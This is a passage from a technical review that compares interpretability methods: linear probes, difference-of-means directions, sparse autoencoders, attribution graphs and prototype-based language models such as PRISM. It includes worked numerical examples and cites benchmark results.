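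The number of labels may partly explain the difference from *AxBench*. Lee and colleagues found that a method restricted to three directions, the first of which is the difference of means, outperformed logistic regression with 200 or fewer examples, but logistic regression was better with 500 or more. Averaging suits small datasets like those in *AxBench* because there is little to estimate, while a probe needs more examples to learn which other coordinates help.

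Lee and colleagues conclude that a single shift in the mean dominates the signal, partly because removing the difference-of-means direction reduced detection to chance, with an AUC of 0.499. But algebra guarantees this result for a linear probe trained on what remains. Removing the direction makes the two class means identical, so the formula above gives w = 0, however many directions separated the classes before. Estimating the direction within each training set, as they did, does not avoid the problem. The direction's performance alone is a fairer measure, and at 0.834 it is substantially below 0.952.

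In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), a classifier sorted a language model's errors on medical questions into three types with 51.4 per cent accuracy. Removing three mean-difference directions lowered this to 25.8 per cent, below the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. But when Liu computed the directions on one half of the data and removed them from the other half, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

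In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained five types of classifier, including a nearest-neighbour classifier, on activations from Gemma-2-9B. The 113 yes-or-no tasks ranged from identifying front-page headlines to recognising basketball players, with up to 1,024 training examples each. Logistic regression most often had the highest AUC on the test data. A likely reason is that distances between activations include many coordinates irrelevant to the task, whereas training a probe can give those coordinates little weight. Feng and colleagues compared Mahalanobis scores with guard models, not with logistic probes, so their results do not show whether Mahalanobis scores or logistic probes would perform better on the same task.

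### When the data change

Detectors of both kinds can fail on data that differ from their examples. In a small test on one model, Lee and colleagues applied their difference-of-means direction to answers the model had generated itself. The AUC was 0.477, no better than guessing, although detection on the original kind of data reached 0.943. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a smaller drop for probes that detect the intent behind a prompt, which reached an AUC of 0.998 on familiar data. When the researchers withheld one dataset at a time from training, the best type of probe averaged 0.918 on the withheld datasets that contained both classes. The researchers explain that intent coincided with surface features of each dataset, so the probes had learned a mixture of the two.

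A probe can still work after the model is replaced. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts in four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction that separated unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on the same set of prompts changed by at most 0.027.

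Two directions can differ considerably and still rank inputs in nearly the same order if they differ mainly in coordinates where the data hardly vary. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, therefore compare two probes u and v with

uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv))

where Σ is the covariance of the new data. This multiplies by the spread, whereas Mahalanobis distance divides by it, because it compares directions instead of points. Suppose the variances are 25 and 0.25, u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 3). The ordinary cosine similarity is 0.32, but the weighted version is 0.96, so the two probes would rank most inputs similarly.

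Ying and colleagues used this measure to compare probes trained on different datasets. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well truthfulness probes transferred between datasets, compared with 44 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity. The figure was at least 93 per cent across the models, layers and subjects they tested. It fell to 79 per cent for difference-of-means probes, because the theory assumes weights close to those of linear discriminant analysis. The method also needs labelled examples of the new data, and an analyst who has these could test the probe on them directly.

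An ordinary cosine can make similar detectors look unrelated. Lee and colleagues also report a cosine similarity of only about 0.12 between the difference-of-means directions of their datasets, but this does not by itself show, as they conclude, that different kinds of hallucination have different geometry. The failed transfer to generated answers is better evidence that a direction does not carry over.

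### Information that the model does not use

Probes and comparisons with averages can both succeed on information that the model never uses. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the later layers depend only on the first. If activations for harmful requests average (0, 1) and those for harmless requests average (0, −1), both a probe and an average-based detector can separate them by the second coordinate, although changing it would not alter the output.

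*Grounding Probes* (2026) presents a hallucination detector that deliberately uses activations that did not cause the answer being checked. They come from an observer model that processes the finished response, whichever model wrote it, and may help to identify a false answer. The detector is a linear probe because a more flexible one could itself compute whether the answer is false, which would make it unclear whether the activations already contained that information in linearly readable form.

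Control tasks test how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels. For a part-of-speech probe, for example, a researcher assigns each distinct word a random tag and uses that tag wherever the word occurs. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

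*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that high accuracy on the control task need not mean that a probe is too flexible, because activations may also contain the information needed for that task. If an activation identifies the word, a probe can map the word to its random tag. The paper's method scored 74.48 per cent on random word tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech.

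A control is more useful when it tests a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained 50 probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly when inserted into another run. Earlier activations helped more often, so a probe could succeed just by recognising an activation's position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes had higher AUCs than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

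A classifier that sees only the text is another useful control. In Tsatsos's test, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than such a classifier's on prompts that included safe requests with alarming words. In *AxBench*, the advantage over a classifier using word counts was less than 0.03.

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information, which only an intervention can test. When Henry removed the difference-of-means direction, the separation between the two groups fell by 66.3 per cent on average, compared with 0.07 per cent for random directions. He calls the direction causal, but removing the direction in which two averages differ is bound to bring them closer, and separation describes the activations, not the model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues measured behaviour in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Strengthening their hallucination direction made the model's answers to multiple-choice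 questions less truthful, and removing it made them more truthful.

Liu found that a direction connected to a model's behaviour may not help correct that behaviour. The study looked at medical questions that a Llama model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.7 per cent from always choosing the larger group. Liu tried to correct the errors with 29 steering set-ups on 1,273 questions, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Erasing the mean-difference information lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions had almost no effect. Liu suggests that the signal overlaps with directions the model needs to answer the questions.

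*Legible Failures* (2026) reports more success in correcting errors in which a model mismatches items listed in its prompt. A probe decodes an answer from the activations, and if that answer differs from the model's output, the method shifts the activations towards it. This raised accuracy in all eight models tested, without access to the correct answers.

The steering results in *AxBench* are another reason not to assume that a vector that detects a concept well will also steer the model well. The difference of means and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high at steering. One possible explanation is that the difference of means points from one group's average to the other's, whereas the best weights for telling the groups apart also correct for the data's spread. In the example with references A and B, the difference of means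 is (2, 2), but the discriminant weights are (0.08, 8). Adding those weights to an activation would change mostly the second coordinate, and could move the activation away from anything the later layers normally receive.

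## Prototypes compared with sparse autoencoders and circuits

A linear probe can only detect a concept that someone has already chosen and labelled. A sparse autoencoder learns directions from unlabelled activations, so it may find concepts that nobody thought to test for. This is its main advantage over probes, which were far better at detecting known concepts in *AxBench*. Circuit analysis traces how such directions influence one another from layer to layer.

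### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the dot product of an activation x with each of its learned directions and adds a bias to each result, which gives the scores W_enc x + b_enc. A threshold rule then sets most of the scores to zero. The numbers that survive are the coefficients f(x). The decoder multiplies each coefficient by an output direction and adds up the results to reconstruct the activation:

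x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

A feature is a pair of directions, one for scoring and one for reconstruction. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a training loss with two parts. One penalises the difference between x and x̂, and the other penalises the use of many features at once.

The threshold rule varies by type of autoencoder. A ReLU autoencoder keeps every positive score, and a JumpReLU autoencoder keeps every score above a limit it learns for each feature. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest positive scores, so it doesn't need a penalty to stay sparse. The public TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, keep 16 of 32,768 features for each word or word fragment (Li, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*).

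Suppose a TopK autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), no biases, and k = 1. For the activation (3, 5), the scores are 3, 5 and 5.8, so the autoencoder keeps only the third feature. The reconstruction is 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64), which leaves an error of (−0.48, 0.36). The error has length 0.6, and its squared length is about 1 per cent of the activation's. Keeping the first two features instead would remove the error but make the description twice as long.

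The errors are larger in practice. Li measured public autoencoders for three Pythia models and found that they left 6 to 22 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. The models may use some of what the autoencoders miss. ProtoPNet has no such gap in its last two layers, because its class scores consist entirely of weighted matches. A sparse autoencoder is also a post hoc tool, so showing that the model relies on the active features requires separate evidence.

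### One direction, three readings

A sparse autoencoder differs most visibly from a prototype in the scoring step. For example, we can compare the reference vector p = (1, 0) with two activations that point the same way.

| Measure | Activation (1, 0) | Activation (10, 0) | Better match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with p | 1 | 10 | (10, 0) |
| Euclidean distance from p | 0 | 9 | (1, 0) |
| Cosine similarity with p | 1 | 1 | neither |

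If length encodes intensity, such as how angry a sentence is, the dot product is the better measure. One feature with direction p = (1, 0) reconstructs the activations at (1, 0) and (10, 0) exactly, with coefficients of 1 and 10. But if the activations at (10, 0) belong to an unrelated concept in the same direction, distance is the better measure, because the dot product with p would be ten times as large for the unrelated concept as for the right one.

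The choice of measure does not always separate prototype methods from sparse autoencoders. TesNet scores its prototypes by projecting activations onto their directions, and PIP-Net's prototypes are channels of the backbone. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead distinguishes the two by whether training ties them to real activations. Its training objective keeps each prototype close to the activations of real training text, whereas a dictionary direction can be useful for reconstruction without resembling any real activation. Researchers have used both ideas, distance and grounding in data, to build hybrids.

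### An encoder that measures distance

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every sparse autoencoder can find only concepts arranged the way its encoder assumes. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else.

One test used six clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, with centres alternately 1 and 3 units from it. A unit-length feature that points at an inner cluster has a dot product of 1 with that cluster's centre. Its dot product with the centres of the two neighbouring outer clusters is 3 × cos 60° = 1.5, so it responds more strongly to both neighbours than to the cluster it points at.

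Their alternative, SpaDE, stores a prototype Wᵢ for each feature and computes the coefficients as

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − Wᵢ‖²)

where training learns the scale λ. Sparsemax turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1, much like softmax, but gives low scores a share of exactly zero. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 3, the shares are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The number of active features can therefore vary from one activation to the next, whereas a TopK autoencoder always has the same limit.

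Hindupur and colleagues scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of its responses that fall in a cluster with the share of that cluster it covers. On an outer cluster, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features reached a perfect score of 1. On an inner cluster they never exceeded 0.5, the score of a feature that responds to the whole cluster and to two others of equal size. SpaDE reached 1 on both. On DINOv2 activations for photographs from ten ImageNet classes, SpaDE also had the features most specific to single classes, and a few of them were perfect.

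Using distance explains less of this gain than one might expect from SpaDE's name. As in the nearest-average classifier, the squared distance contains a term ‖x‖² that is the same for every prototype. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change sparsemax's output, so an encoder that computed the dot products 2λWᵢ·x, subtracted λ‖Wᵢ‖² as a bias and applied sparsemax would produce identical coefficients. SpaDE differs from a ReLU autoencoder mainly in that its coefficients must add up to a fixed total, so one can grow only if others shrink, and in that its training penalty pulls active prototypes towards the data.

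Because the prototypes compete, a high coefficient doesn't necessarily mean a close match. As with softmax, adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the coefficients unchanged, so an activation far from every prototype can have the same coefficients as one nearby. An auditor would need to see the distances too.

Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that SpaDE is the best design for every purpose, and they studied only concepts that exclude one another. A later paper, *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), supports their caution. It compares eight kinds of sparse autoencoder on OthelloGPT, a 25-million-parameter model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. The researchers tried to detect illegal moves from how far the representation shifts between consecutive moves. The raw activations gave an AUC of about 0.68. The best autoencoder, Gated SAE,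 gave about 0.75, ahead of SpaDE and a cosine-similarity version of it. Two of the three researchers had helped to design SpaDE, so they had no reason to favour its rival. However, detecting sudden shifts is a different task from isolating concepts.

### Dictionaries built from real activations

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the dot-product encoder but restricts the output directions. It groups the training activations into 32,000 clusters and requires every output direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In matrix form, the dictionary is D = WC, where C holds the fixed centres and training adjusts only the weights W. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, lets each direction differ from its average by a small, limited amount.

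An average of real activations may not resemble any of them, as in the example of the sparrows facing left and right. But Fel and colleagues also measured how far the dictionary's directions were from real data, and on DINOv2 the distance was 0.060 for RA-SAE and 0.551 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. The constraint barely reduced reconstruction quality, since RA-SAE explained 89.34 per cent of the variance and TopK 89.52 per cent.

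They also checked whether the dictionaries contained directions that a classifier uses. For each class, they found the feature most closely aligned with the weights of the classifier's last layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. With 32,000 features on the image network ConvNeXt, the average alignment was 0.17 for TopK and 0.56 for the best RA-SAE. In another test, they made collages of four objects each and checked whether a single feature could signal each object's presence. With DINOv2, RA-SAE was right 94.5 per cent of the time and TopK was right 81.4 per cent of the time.

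The main result was that RA-SAE learned more stable dictionaries than TopK. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points often learn different dictionaries, which makes it hard to tell which features belong to the network and which come from the training run. Fel and colleagues matched the features of separate runs as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which was 0.542 for TopK and 0.927 for RA-SAE.

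Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute this result to how the autoencoders are initialised. Each RA-SAE run starts with the cluster centres as its dictionary, so two runs are identical before training. The ordinary autoencoders start from unrelated random directions. When Brzozowski and Chung initialised an ordinary TopK autoencoder with the same cluster centres, it became more stable than the archetypal one. In the table, distance is the average cosine distance between paired features from two runs, and the other figures are the share of variance explained.

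| Design | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, starting from cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

They also started archetypal autoencoders from random weights. After 50 million tokens (words or word fragments), the average distance between a feature in one run and its nearest counterpart in the other was 0.35, compared with 0.17 for TopK. If the constraint itself led runs to the same solution, the archetypal distance should have been lower.

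Cosine similarity made the problem worse. Activations often lie far from the origin, so the cluster centres all point in roughly the same direction from it. On DINOv2, the average similarity between different centres was 0.298, and it fell to about zero once Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues say they standardised their data, which would have removed the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no standardisation step in the public code.

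The criticism is convincing on stability, although the image test used only one class (rabbits), the language test used only one layer, and neither tried other settings. It doesn't address the evidence that archetypal features lie closer to real activations and align better with a classifier's weights. Starting every run from the same centres can be a sensible way to get repeatable results, but the resulting agreement doesn't show whether the features reflect the network.

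### Unstable features and their labels

Ordinary sparse autoencoders are known to learn different features in different training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted a feature as shared if its scoring direction and its output direction both matched the same feature in another run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders for Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their features, and autoencoders for Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 features shared 30 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in any one run appeared in none of the others.

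Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, a more encouraging result. Most features reappeared either in nearly all runs or in almost none. The 75 per cent figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they compared only output directions and used a different model and a smaller dictionary.

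Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word prediction than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features also tended to span the same region of the latent space in every run, so different runs may represent the same information along different axes. The researchers built more stable autoencoders by collecting features from several runs and keeping those that recurred most often, and these autoencoders explained about as much variance. An auditor could ask for a check that a feature recurs across runs before accepting it as evidence, but this requires several training runs.

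Sparse autoencoder features have no labels at first, so researchers usually have a language model write a label for each feature after reading passages that activate it. Paulo and Belrose tested such labels by checking how well they predicted which of 200 passages activated the feature. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. A feature whose label scores well may still not be reproducible. One label, for definite articles and similar words in formal legal language, scored 0.91, but its feature had no close counterpart in the second run.

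A feature's label can still hint that the feature is unstable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of the labels for unstable features and 11.3 per cent of those for stable ones. They also cite earlier work in which autoencoders received plausible labels when trained on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Prototypes can mislead too, since a patch can suggest the wrong reason for a match, but an auditor can at least look up the training example behind a projected prototype.

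### What circuit analysis adds

A prototype explanation shows which reference an activation matched, but not how the backbone computed that activation from pixels or words. A list of sparse autoencoder features from a single layer does not show this either. Researchers use circuit analysis to try to trace the intermediate steps.

Many recent studies use attribution graphs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed these in *Circuit Tracing* on an 18-layer language model, then applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They train a component called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate some of the model's layers using sparse features, and substitute it for those layers. The graph for a prompt connects input words, active features and possible output words. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the weight of a connection as the source feature's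 activation times its effective weight on the target, so a feature with an activation of 4 and an effective weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to the target.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could first identify the state as Texas and then answer "Austin", or it may have memorised the answer. An attribution graph with a strong path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin" suggests that the model identified the state first. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model sort the features of such graphs into labelled groups. For 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals, one of the groups corresponded to the intermediate step.

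A path in the graph is only a hypothesis, because the graph describes a simplified copy of the model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that this copy is a linear approximation around one prompt with attention held fixed, so the graph cannot show why the model attended to one word and not another. Researchers therefore test the path in the original model by suppressing the features for Texas, or replacing them with features for another state, and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. Hanna and Ameisen set a similar standard for whether a model plans a rhyme. A feature for the rhyming word must be active before the model writes the word, and must also influence what it writes. The second condition rules out information that is present but unused.

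Li tested how well attribution graphs predict the results of interventions. Li set one sparse autoencoder feature to zero at one layer and compared the actual change in the next layer's features with the change the graph predicted. An error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and predicting no change gives an error of 1. For one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, the graph's median error was 0.739.

The graph fails because it treats the set of active features as fixed, and an intervention can change that set. Suppose a TopK autoencoder keeps two features and the three highest scores are 5, 3.1 and 3.0. If the intervention lowers the second score to 2.9, the third feature replaces the second. The second feature's coefficient falls from 3.1 to zero and the third's rises from zero to 3.0, but the graph predicts only a drop of 0.2 in the second. Across five pairs of TopK autoencoders, zeroing one feature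 changed the set of active features in 74 to 89 per cent of cases.

Li's corrected version, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects the top k again, which reduced the median error to 0.121. But when Li wrote the predicted coefficients back into the model, the margin graph predicted changes in the model's preference between singular and plural verbs less accurately than the ordinary graph did. The features that switched on or off implied a larger change in the activation than the model made. These jumps came partly from the autoencoder's cut-off, and a graph can predict them correctly while still predicting the model's behaviour incorrectly.

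These tests covered models of 70 and 160 million parameters and sparse autoencoders instead of Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders, so the error may differ in larger studies. The error also depends on the threshold rule. In a pair of ReLU autoencoders, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5 per cent of the change, compared with 73 to 84 per cent for the TopK pairs. Running the intervention avoids the prediction problem and, for the numbers of interventions Li timed, was also faster than computing the margin graph.

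Reading the graphs takes a lot of work. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced 86 features in FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. After pruning, the median graph had 310 nodes for image-side features and 493 for text-side features. At 30 seconds per node, a person would need about two and a half to four hours to inspect one graph, and each output needs its own graph. Inspecting every prototype in the bird model would take about 17 hours at the same pace, but only has to be done once. Automatic grouping of the kind Patel and colleagues tested shortens the work, though the groups then need validation as well. *ADAG* (2026) traces circuits through the model's own neurons, which avoids the dictionary and its reconstruction error. It also groups and describes the nodes automatically.

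### The four tests side by side

Circuits give the most direct evidence that a model used an intermediate step, while prototypes explain most exactly how the last layers computed a score. An analyst could combine the two by tracing a circuit through the backbone of a prototype network.

Sparse autoencoders have been applied to larger models than prototypes have, partly because researchers can fit them to a finished model, as they can probes and transcoders. Paulo and Belrose note that others have trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers can also fine-tune prototypes onto a finished model, but Ley and colleagues got the clearest prototypes by training them together with the backbone from scratch, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Their prototype language models have up to 1.6 billion parameters, and the repaired text classifiers described earlier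 used Llama-2-7b as a backbone. Running a method on a large model is not evidence that its explanations pass the tests there.

| | Built-in prototypes | Linear probes | Sparse autoencoders | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model use the stated reason? | Yes in the last layers, by design | Unknown without an intervention | Unknown without an intervention | Supported if interventions on the original model agree |
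| Is the reason enough for the output? | The full list is; a short list often isn't (239 prototypes on average for birds) | No, a probe detects one piece of information | Not guaranteed; 6 to 22% of variance missing in public examples | Only partly, because the graph simplifies the model and leaves out weak paths |
| Do people understand it correctly? | Often; 69% found the matched region with the best method | The concept has a clear name, but the probe may track something correlated with it | Depends on labels, which averaged 0.72 out of 1 in one test | Depends on feature labels and on how someone groups the nodes |
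| Does changing it change the output as predicted? | Exactly, for the last layers; other prototypes may carry the same information | Sometimes; good detection doesn't guarantee control | Strongly for stable features, weakly for unstable ones | Often the main test, but graphs can mispredict the size of the effect |
| Main cost | Training or fine-tuning a model, often with some loss of accuracy | Labelled examples | Training on billions of tokens, then labelling thousands of features | A new graph of hundreds of nodes for each output |
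| Largest model in these studies | 1.6 billion parameters as a language model, 7 billion as a classifier's backbone | 70 billion parameters | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

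## Language models that predict through prototypes

A language model chooses every token it writes from a vocabulary of about 50,000, whereas a bird classifier chooses among 200 species and the text classifiers described earlier choose among a few labels. PRISM, the design in *Prototype Language Models*, attaches a short list of prototypes to each token choice. Ley and colleagues trained PRISM models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters.

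The paper is a preprint from July 2026. Three of its four authors list Guide Labs as an affiliation, and one of them is the company's chief executive. Guide Labs calls itself "product-focused" and aims to build interpretable AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

### The cost of ProtoPNet's last layer

ProtoPNet's last layer has one weight for every pairing of a prototype with a class, so the bird model, with 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, needs 400,000 weights. Ley and Adebayo (2025) calculate in *PRISM*, an earlier account on the company's website, that the same 2,000 prototypes would need 100 million weights if each token in the vocabulary counted as a class. But 2,000 prototypes would be very few for a language model. At ProtoPNet's ten per class, it would have 500,000 prototypes and 25 billion weights in this layer. Even the 16,384 prototypes of the largest PRISM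 would need about 820 million weights, more than half the number in the rest of the model.

The model would also have to reuse these weights for every token. In small experiments on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, a model with a ProtoPNet-style layer took up to three times as long to train to the same perplexity.

PRISM avoids the extra matrix by reusing one that every language model already has. An ordinary model multiplies its final activation z by this matrix, W, to get one score per token. A prototype p is a vector in the same latent space as z, so multiplying it by W also gives a score for every token. Ley and colleagues call these scores the prototype's signature. Each prototype adds only as many numbers as an activation has. In the largest model that is 1,600, so 16,384 prototypes add about 26 million numbers.

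The saving makes training less flexible. A prototype's position in PRISM's latent space determines its effect on the scores of all 50,000 tokens at once, whereas training in ProtoPNet can adjust the weight between one prototype and one class without changing anything else.

### From an activation to token scores

The backbone is an ordinary transformer, and everything specific to PRISM happens after it. For each position in the text:

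1. The model computes the cosine similarity between the activation z and every prototype, and replaces negative values with zero.
2. It keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. The largest model keeps 32 out of 16,384.
3. It multiplies each remaining prototype pᵢ by its score aᵢ and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction ẑ = Σ aᵢpᵢ.
4. It subtracts the reconstruction from the activation. The difference r = z − ẑ is the residual, the part that the active prototypes do not account for.

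Multiplying both parts by W splits every token's score into contributions:

Wz = Wr + Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ)

Suppose the latent space has two dimensions and z = (3, 4). The two active prototypes are p₁ = (0, 4.5) and p₂ = (4.5, 0), with similarity scores of 0.8 and 0.6. The reconstruction is (2.7, 3.6) and the residual is (0.3, 0.4). If W has the row (0.5, 1) for the token "help" and (1, −0.5) for "bit", the token scores break down as follows.

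| Source | Points for "help" | Points for "bit" |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 3.60 | −1.80 |
| p₂ | 1.35 | 2.70 |
| Residual | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Total | 5.50 | 1.00 |

Ley and Adebayo say they excluded negative similarity scores so that every explanation would take the form "this looks like that". But a resemblance can still count against a token, because a prototype's signature can contain negative numbers. Here, the match with p₁ subtracts 1.8 points from "bit". A reader therefore has to look at the contributions as well as the similarity scores.

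Cosine similarity ignores length, so doubling z would leave the scores and the reconstruction unchanged, and all the extra length would go into the residual. This probably matters little in practice, because the backbone's last step normalises the activations, which keeps their lengths similar.

### A sum that holds for any vectors

Ley and Adebayo call this breakdown faithful. Its arithmetic is exact, but it would be exact for any set of vectors, because the residual is defined as the remainder. In the same example, we can replace both prototypes with a single arbitrary vector q = (10, 0), whose similarity score is 0.6. It contributes 3 points to "help" and 6 to "bit", the residual contributes 2.5 and −5, and the totals are still 5.5 and 1. An explanation that displayed only q would show it contributing 6 points to "bit", whose total score is 1.

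The reconstruction and the residual always add up to z, so the model's output is Wz, as in an ordinary language model. If you removed every prototype from a trained PRISM and passed z straight to W, every token would get the same score as before, whereas ProtoPNet can't compute class scores without its prototypes. PRISM's prediction therefore doesn't depend on the comparison with prototypes as ProtoPNet's does. This makes it harder to settle whether the model used the stated reason, which is the first test of an auditable explanation.

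Taken literally, the equations also imply that next-token errors don't train the prototypes directly. Moving a prototype changes ẑ and r by opposite amounts, so the prediction stays the same. The prototypes must learn from other terms in the training loss.

The breakdown is informative only if the residual is small, so that the listed prototypes account for most of the score, and if each prototype lies close to activations of real text, so that a training passage shown beside it fairly represents it. Training has to produce both properties, because the equation does not guarantee them.

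### Four losses and no projection

The training loss is a weighted sum of four terms:

- Next-token loss: the usual cross-entropy, applied to the actual next token.
- Reconstruction loss: the average squared length of the residual, ‖z − ẑ‖².
- Prototype pull: −(1/K) Σᵢ maxₜ aₜᵢ, where aₜᵢ is the score of prototype i at position t and K is the number of prototypes. It draws each prototype towards the most similar activation in the batch.
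- Token pull: −(1/n) Σₜ maxᵢ aₜᵢ, where n is the number of positions. It draws each activation towards its most similar prototype.

Suppose a batch has three positions. One prototype scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0 on them, and another scores 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. The prototype pull averages each prototype's best score, (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. The token pull averages the best score at each position, (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.63. The second position has the lowest best score, 0.4, and raising it slightly would improve only the token pull.

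ProtoPNet's predecessor, which used a decoder to draw its prototypes, had the same two pulls as PRISM. PRISM has no equivalent of ProtoPNet's separation cost, because its prototypes do not belong to classes. Both of PRISM's pulls count only the top k scores at each position. A prototype that is not among the top k at any position in a batch is therefore not pulled by that batch, and could in principle remain far from the data.

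The prototypes start as random vectors, and training never projects them onto real activations. Ley and colleagues explain that an activation in a language model represents a range of possible next tokens, while the training text contains only the one that followed. They prefer to treat each prototype as the centre of a cluster, and leave projection for later work.

The argument isn't entirely convincing. Projection would copy the activation, not the observed token, and multiplying that activation by W still gives scores for the whole vocabulary. The accuracy lost to projection varied widely among the text classifiers, and projection's effect on PRISM is unknown.

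Without projection, an auditor can't check that a prototype is identical to the activation of a known passage. Ley and colleagues use a less strict measure called coverage, which takes each prototype's highest similarity score over a long stretch of validation text and averages these scores over all prototypes. A coverage of 1 would mean that every prototype points in the same direction as some real activation. At a cosine of 0.987, two vectors of equal length are 16 per cent of that length apart. Coverage also requires only one nearby activation per prototype, so a high value does not guarantee that each prototype is at the centre of a coherent group.

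### "Fixed with a little ..."

Ley and colleagues illustrate the method with a sentence about a boy called Timmy, who learns that a broken thing "can be fixed with a little ...". Their model, a small PRISM trained on TinyStories, had 1,024 prototypes, 16 of which were active at each position. It gave high probabilities to "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience". The published explanation shows four of the active prototypes.

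| Prototype | Ley and colleagues' reading | Tokens it supports |
|---|---|---|
| P605 | idiom or set phrase | bit |
| P76 | practical action | help, work, fix |
| P884 | abstract kinds of repair | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |
| P497 | social support | help, love, patience |

Unlike a single probability for each token, the breakdown shows the separate reasons for a prediction. "Bit" comes mainly from the prototype for the phrase "a little bit", while "help" comes from the prototypes for practical action and social support together. The training passages nearest to P884 mention care and love, effort, and creativity, which fits the tokens this prototype supports.

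The figure groups the remaining twelve prototypes and, according to its caption, the residual in a single column marked "Other". To check whether the four named prototypes are enough to put "help" ahead of "bit", a reader would have to add up the points for both tokens and see how much lies in that column. ProtoPNet's displays have the same weakness, but it is worse in a language model, where a 100-token reply from the largest PRISM comes with 3,200 prototype contributions.

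Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, named the largest model's prototypes using the tokens each prototype favours and summaries of the passages that activate it. These names can be misleading. For example, prototype 8630 is labelled "psychological concepts", and its top tokens are "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership", but both of the published passages that activate it end in "a sense of". The prototype seems to complete that phrase, though a reader who saw only the label might think it responds to a topic.

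Another prototype completes place names. One of its training passages ends with "The Riverwalk in San", where the correct continuation is "Antonio", but the prototype's signature ranks "Francisco" and "Diego" higher. Signatures are fixed, so the prototype ranks tokens in the same order wherever it is active. Information specific to the sentence has to come from other prototypes or the residual.

Ley and Adebayo estimate that about 35 per cent of the largest model's prototypes specialise in the forms of words and 20 per cent in grammar, while medicine and biology account for 7 per cent and science and technology for 5 per cent. An accurate explanation will therefore be about grammar for many tokens. A person would need about 137 hours to read all 16,384 prototypes at 30 seconds each, compared with 17 hours for the original bird model.

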